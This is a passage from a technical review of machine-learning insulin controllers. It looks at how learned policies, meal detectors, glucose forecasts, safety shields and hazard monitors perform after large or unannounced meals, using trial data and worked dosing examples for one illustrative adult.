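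A network trained to copy an existing controller is easier to check on rare meals than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which has no reference doses to compare against. A developer can run both the network and the original controller on a simulated 200 g dinner and measure how much their doses differ, though the controller's doses may not be the best ones for the patient.

A later version of the network needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, a difference that would change glucose by about 1 mg/dL in the example adult. They found no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. With a dose every five minutes, the other 1% amounts to about three doses a day. The overall percentage would not show whether these larger differences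 all came after unusual meals.

### Unannounced meals in people

Trials in people are more encouraging about everyday unannounced meals than about large ones. In the FCL@Home trial, 34 adults and adolescents used AIDANET without meal boluses, first in a hotel and then at home for a week. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, by Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, compares this with the participants' usual hybrid systems, which they had used with four meal boluses a day. Mean glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL, and time below 70 and below 54 mg/dL was no worse than with usual care by the trial's standard.

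Some of this improvement may reflect how well the participants' usual treatment was working. Close Concerns reports that people with poorer glucose control at the start gained the most. Breton also said that even with AIDANET, users who announce meals generally get better glucose levels after eating.

Other trials compared time in range with and without announcements.

| System | Participants | In range with announcements | In range without announcements |
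|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 73 adults | 69% | 66% |
| MiniMed's Vivera | 14 adults | 83% | 74% |
| AIDANET with the smaller network | 6 adults | 63.9% on usual hybrid systems | 67.7% |

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports the open-source result. After adjustment for earlier glucose control, the result was 2.2 percentage points worse without announcements, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. With Vivera, an algorithm that detects meals and gives automatic boluses, time in range fell nine points when adults stopped announcing meals and was 78% when they chose which meals to announce. In the six-person AIDANET pilot, time below 70 mg/dL was 1.8% on days without announcements and 0.9% under usual care, but the sample is too small to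 show whether that difference is real.

An analysis of 128,177 users of MiniMed's 780G pump also suggests that boluses matter. Close Concerns reports that each additional on-time meal bolus was associated with up to nine more percentage points of time in range. People who remember their boluses may also manage their diabetes better in other ways, so the boluses may not explain the whole difference.

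These averages combine breakfasts, dinners, nights and days with little food, so they can hide a bad evening after a very large meal. Trials of single meals show the effect of a meal more directly. In *The CRUMB study*, adolescents ate small unannounced breakfasts, and both PID and MPC systems returned glucose to its starting level within four hours. The study found no safety concerns, and PID responded more strongly than MPC. However, in the crossover trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, both kinds of controller left glucose above range five hours after an unannounced 65 g meal. PID did worse than MPC in that trial, so its stronger response in *The CRUMB study* may depend on the particular product and its settings.

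A 150 g dinner is more than twice the size of that 65 g meal, so both controllers would probably control glucose less well after it. But these results can't show how high glucose would rise, or whether a series of late corrections would then push it too low.

### What a narrow role gives up

People who favour a larger role for learning can object that limiting the network to protect patients leaves them with the conventional controller's problems. MPC did badly on the large unannounced meals in the simulations by Lv and colleagues, and a 3-unit priming dose would help little. After a 150 g dinner, the main controller would still have to supply about 12 units, mostly after glucose had risen.

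A narrow role may also waste reinforcement learning's main strength, which is weighing a dose now against its effects hours later. A policy that controls all the insulin can learn to give a large early dose and then cut back. If another algorithm takes over after the priming dose, the network has to learn to compensate for how that algorithm doses. DPARC, which has reached supervised tests in pigs, instead gives one network control of the whole process.

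Two trials in the review by Wu and colleagues suggest that a limited component can help a lot. The first tested an MPC-based system with and without automatic meal detection in 11 adolescents. With meal detection, glucose was still above 180 mg/dL for 58.0% of the four hours after lunch, compared with 74.2% without it. The median time below 70 mg/dL was zero in both cases.

The second trial analysed 13 adults. Its meal detector found 83.3% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, and sorted them into five sizes. Compared with MPC alone, time above 180 mg/dL in the four hours after meals fell by 10.8 percentage points, with no significant change in low glucose. Sorting meals by size also limits the dose, because the detector should treat any meal bigger than the largest category as belonging to that category. The patient would then get too little insulin for a huge meal.

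However, about one in six of the detector's alarms was false. A participant or investigator also changed the bolus after 54.5% of the correct detections, by an average of 0.35 units. A fully automatic system would have to work without these adjustments, and its false alarms would lead directly to unneeded insulin.

Raising the cap on the learned dose would help with large meals but make false alarms more dangerous. For the example adult, a 6-unit dose would cover about 60 g of carbohydrate, but without a meal it could lower glucose by 214 mg/dL. To limit that risk, the controller could allow a larger dose only when the user confirms that they are eating. The six-person AIDANET pilot included a simplified announcement called Easy Bolus, which doesn't require carbohydrate counting. Time in range was 70.5% with it, the highest of the methods tested, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.5%. Six people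 are far too few to establish which method is best, but pressing a button before an unusually large dinner is much less work than counting the carbohydrate in every meal.

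## Whether safeguards still work on the meals that defeat the policy

Most safeguards use the same sensor readings, past insulin doses and user-entered meal information as the policy, so misleading information can make both fail at the same time. An unannounced meal is the milder problem, because it makes most forecasts too low and most safeguards too cautious, at least for the first hour. An announced meal that digests slowly, or that the person doesn't finish, makes the forecast too high. A safety check can then approve an overdose, and there is little time to correct the mistake.

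### The timing of a large unannounced meal

In the earlier example, an adult eats an unannounced 150 g meal at 18:00, with glucose at 130 mg/dL, and receives 8 units of insulin by 19:00 and another 10 by 20:30. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that a meal takes 15 to 30 minutes to visibly affect glucose, and sensor lag adds to the delay. In the 36 studies in their review that report a detection time, the average was 29 minutes, and many detectors took between 25 and 60 minutes. A learned policy doesn't need a separate detector, but it has to wait for the same rise in glucose.

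The table combines these delays with the insulin timings given earlier.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | The meal begins |
| 18:15–18:30 | Glucose visibly starts to rise |
| 18:25–19:00 | A typical detector finds the meal |
| 18:35–19:15 | Insulin given at detection starts to act |
| 19:25–21:00 | That insulin reaches its peak effect |
| 20:04 | Total meal insulin passes the 15.1 units the meal requires |
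| 20:30 | Last moment at which stopping the pump can prevent a low |
| 21:20–23:00 | A human gut finishes absorbing the carbohydrate |
| 21:30–22:30 | The policy's last doses reach their peak effect |

The 20:30 deadline is calculated from the excess insulin. By then, the adult has received 2.9 units too many, which would eventually take glucose to about 27 mg/dL. Stopping basal insulin for two hours withholds 1.26 units and raises the predicted glucose by 45 mg/dL, to 72 mg/dL. One more five-minute dose at the same rate would lower it to 52 mg/dL. The true deadline is probably a few minutes earlier, since some of the withheld insulin would have acted too late to matter.

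Two hours of suspension therefore makes up for only about 11 minutes of dosing at this rate. The deadline also passes while glucose is still high, so a low-glucose alarm would not have gone off. Basal-IQ, a commercial suspension feature described in *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, forecasts glucose only 30 minutes ahead and stops insulin if the forecast reaches 80 mg/dL. According to the same position statement, suspension works too slowly to treat a low, and most lows in pregnancy, when women need large mealtime boluses, come one and a half to four hours after the bolus.

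Suspension helps with small errors. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* describes 52 suspensions in ten people who ate no extra carbohydrate, none of which was associated with a low. The suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average and replaced about 7 g of carbohydrate. In the longer ones, glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL. An excess of 2.9 units of insulin corresponds to about 29 g of carbohydrate, about four times what these suspensions replaced.

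### Detecting a meal without knowing its size

A large meal should be easier to detect than a small one because glucose rises further, but a safe dose also requires an estimate of the meal's size. One simulated detector in the review by Ibrahim and colleagues had an average error of 23.1%. For a 150 g meal, overestimating by that much adds 3.5 units of insulin and lowers glucose by about 125 mg/dL, which would be life-threatening. The error could be larger for a meal outside the range used to develop the detector.

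The median detector in the review missed 12% of meals. Reported false alarms ranged from roughly one every 20 days to one a day. More sensitive detectors tend to raise more false alarms.

Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024) had to make this choice in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, where neural networks choose a bolus when a detector finds a meal. They rejected the detector's most sensitive setting because its false alarms would cause extremely low glucose, and they turned detection off between 23:00 and 6:00. In 68 virtual adults, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a system whose users announced meals with some carbohydrate-counting errors.

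The networks in that system don't receive the meal's carbohydrate content. Each one covers a particular meal of the day and range of starting glucose, so a 150 g dinner would probably get a bolus suited to an ordinary dinner. That would be too little insulin, which is safer than too much, and a separate cap on insulin on board limits later doses.

Ibrahim and colleagues advise against a large corrective bolus when the controller detects a meal late, because by then glucose already reflects both the food and earlier insulin. They prefer frequent small boluses or changes to the basal rate. Their advice seems right for very large meals, but the example above shows that small doses can add up to an overdose if the controller doesn't track their total.

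### Three ways a glucose forecast can be wrong

A shield compares forecast glucose with a lower and an upper limit. Whether it protects the patient depends on the direction of the forecast error.

| Meal | Forecast | Check against lows | Check against highs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and unannounced | Too low at first | May block insulin the person needs | Favours more insulin once the forecast follows the rise |
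| Large, announced and slow to absorb | Too high for the first few hours | May pass an overdose | May favour more insulin |
| Announced but not finished | Too high until the readings correct it | May pass an overdose | May favour more insulin |

With an unannounced meal, the adult's glucose might be 150 mg/dL at 18:35. If the forecast includes no further carbohydrate and counts a dose's full effect, a lower limit of 80 mg/dL allows about 2 units, although the meal requires 15.1. A two-hour forecast would allow somewhat more, because part of the dose acts after the two hours. The check is therefore too cautious at first, and glucose rises higher than necessary.

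Once the forecaster detects the rise, the check against high glucose starts to favour larger doses. In the shield by Kwon and colleagues, this stops when glucose passes the upper limit, because every option then fails that check and gets the same penalty. The check against low glucose remains, but a two-hour forecast made at 20:25 ends at 22:25, when the last doses may only just be reaching their peak, so glucose could fall too low after the forecast ends. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals may invalidate their forecasts.

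An unannounced meal at least produces a visible error, because glucose rises well above the forecast. One detector in the review by Ibrahim and colleagues reports a meal when glucose leaves the forecast's 95% range.

Suppose the adult announces a slowly absorbed pizza with 150 g of carbohydrate and gets the full 15.1 units at the start. At the emptying rates of 2 to 3 kcal per minute given earlier, between 60 and 90 g of carbohydrate reaches the blood in the first two hours. If the forecast assumes 90 g and only 60 g arrives, the predicted glucose is 108 mg/dL too high by then. The remaining carbohydrate arrives later, so the person's glucose could fall too low first and rise too high several hours later.

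If the adult announces a 150 g meal but leaves 30 g uneaten, the bolus is 3 units too large. Glucose then falls toward 22 mg/dL while the forecast is still 130 mg/dL. A good forecaster will correct itself as readings drop below the forecast, but by then the insulin is already in the body.

A much smaller error is enough to let an unsafe dose through. The shield's limit of 80 mg/dL is 10 mg/dL above the start of hypoglycaemia. A dose with a forecast minimum of 84 mg/dL passes, but if that forecast is 20 mg/dL too high, true glucose falls to 64 mg/dL. An overestimate of 20 mg/dL corresponds to misjudging a very large dinner by less than 6 g of carbohydrate, about a third of a slice of bread.

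Widening the margin helps only up to a point. Allowing for the 30 g left on the plate would require a lower limit of 178 mg/dL, and the upper limit is just under 180, so almost every useful dose would fail one check or the other. Splitting the bolus would work better here. The pump could deliver part of it at the start and the rest once the readings show that the food is being absorbed, but glucose would be higher when the meal is absorbed quickly.

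### Disagreement and model predictive control on the same meals

An ensemble is unlikely to detect a slow or unfinished meal in time. When the adult announces the pizza, the policies receive a carbohydrate count and a normal glucose reading, as they would for a meal that digests on schedule. If the count is within the training range, nothing in these inputs should make their doses differ. The doses may diverge later, when glucose falls unexpectedly with a lot of insulin on board, but by then the bolus is already active. Divergence is more likely when a meal is unannounced.

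Measures of uncertainty also differ greatly in how well they track actual error. In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) tested half-hour glucose forecasts on records from 25 people with type 1 diabetes. With dropout, the correlation between a forecast's uncertainty and its actual error was only 0.15 to 0.23. With evidential regression, which trains a network to output a probability distribution instead of a single value, it was 0.63 to 0.68. HyCPAP's masks are a compromise between dropout and separate networks, and these results don't show how well they would do. The records came from daily life, and the tests did not examine very large meals separately.

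MPC handles an unannounced meal better because it usually gives too little insulin when its model includes no carbohydrate, as it did in the large-meal test by Lv and colleagues. But if the user announces food that arrives late or not at all, MPC uses the same wrong carbohydrate count as the shield and the bolus calculator, so falling back on it offers little protection. Lv and colleagues did not test unfinished meals.

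### Forecasts that get the effect of insulin backwards

A forecaster can also be wrong when the carbohydrate count is correct. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested forecasters on data from four clinical trials and found typical errors of 22 to 35 mg/dL in one-hour forecasts. If those errors were normally distributed around zero, between 32% and 39% of forecasts would be more than 10 mg/dL too high, so the shield's margin would fail far more often than the 5% a designer might hope for.

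The forecasters also gave less reliable warnings of lows that began soon after a bolus. Namazi and Shakeri set each forecaster to give about two false alarms a day, then counted how many lows it predicted at least 15 minutes ahead. On average, the forecasters predicted 49.5% of the lows that began within half an hour of a bolus and 67.6% of all other lows. Earlier insulin usually contributes more to a low soon after a bolus than the bolus itself, which has barely begun to act. Repeated corrections after a large meal could lead to such lows.

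A shield also has to predict how glucose would change if the dose were different. Namazi and Shakeri trained forecasters on simulated patients using Control-IQ, a commercial controller, then changed the insulin and compared the forecasts with the simulator's results. For changes in basal insulin, six of the seven forecasters got the direction of the effect right in fewer than 10% of cases after four hours. These six predicted that more insulin would raise glucose, while the seventh's predictions did not depend on insulin.

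This is probably because Control-IQ gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In the training data, higher insulin doses therefore tend to be followed by higher glucose, even though insulin lowers it. After a large meal, glucose and insulin both stay high for hours, so a shield with this fault could approve extra insulin when it would be most harmful.

Forecasts for boluses were better. The best model got the direction right 85.7% of the time, but it picked the best bolus in only 6% of cases. Kwon and colleagues trained their forecaster on data from a policy that also doses in response to glucose, so the forecaster could have learned a similar false link. This is less likely because their system changes boluses and not basal insulin, but it is still possible.

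### Hazard monitors

A hazard monitor checks the controller's commands and replaces those it classifies as dangerous. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues built one in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021). It uses rules about glucose, insulin on board and their trends, with limits fitted to each patient. They tested it by injecting faults into simulated controllers, such as a false glucose reading or a maximum insulin rate.

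The monitor warned of hazards about two hours ahead on average and prevented 54% of them. A monitor based on MPC, which checked only the next predicted reading, warned at least 1.6 hours later and prevented 4.3%. Earlier warning made a large difference, but nearly half the hazards still occurred. The researchers note that having only an insulin pump limited recovery.

These simulations contained no meals, and the rules appear to have a weakness after large ones. Every rule against too much insulin applies only when glucose is below its target or a separate low limit. While glucose is high after a 150 g dinner, none of them would stop the policy from repeatedly adding insulin. Other rules forbid reducing insulin when glucose is high, but only while insulin on board is within the patient's limit.

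The study also tested the monitors on a kind of distribution shift. When machine-learning monitors trained on runs with faults were tested on fault-free runs, their F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms, dropped by at least 48.9%. The rule-based monitor's score fell by 3.9%. Simple rules may therefore transfer better to new conditions, if they cover the danger in question.

A later monitor combines rules with neural networks that forecast 30 minutes and two hours ahead. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) reports that it prevented 92.8% of simulated hazards, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a purely data-driven method. But the patients again ate nothing during the simulations, and the test faults were the same kinds as the training faults. The result is good evidence that the monitor can handle a faulty controller overnight, but little evidence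 that it would work after a large dinner.

### Guarantees based on ordinary meals

Some controllers are mathematically proven safe, but only within stated limits. The controller in *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in all 300 three-day simulations, even when the patients' physiology varied. But meal sizes varied by no more than 20 g, and the pump could deliver at most 8.6 units of insulin an hour. At that rate, delivering the 15.1 units for a 150 g dinner would take an hour and three quarters. About 14 g of carbohydrate without insulin to cover it raises the example adult's glucose from 130 to 180 mg/dL, so no controller with that delivery limit could realistically keep glucose in range after such a meal.

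Conformal prediction, which TSODE uses to set its safety margin, guarantees at the 95% level that the next forecast error will fall within the margin at least 95% of the time. This holds as long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. The method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the error distribution.

As with the shield's theorem, the 95% guarantee holds on average over all cases. Suppose a developer calibrates the margin on 1,000 meals, five of which are very large. The forecast could be 100 mg/dL too high for all five without affecting the margin, because the method allows about 50 misses. If the calibration data contained no very large meals, even the average guarantee would not apply to a person who ate them regularly.

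*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases inside the predicted range fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of how large the drop would be. By analogy, an alarm that correctly identifies an unfamiliar meal may not show whether the glucose forecast is slightly wrong or useless.

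A developer can widen the margin to allow for some shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this for systems that check safety rules while they run, but the guarantee requires an upper bound on how far the new conditions differ from the old. If one meal in 100 were unlike anything in the calibration data, covering 96% of past errors would restore 95% coverage overall, but the misses could still include every unusual meal.

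Kwon and colleagues likewise observe that the formal guarantees of conformal shields often don't hold when conditions change. Nobody appears to have tested such a shield on an insulin controller with meals larger than those used for calibration. A useful test would be to calibrate the shield on meals up to 100 g, then report its errors on 150 g meals separately, including those that digest slowly and those the patient doesn't finish.
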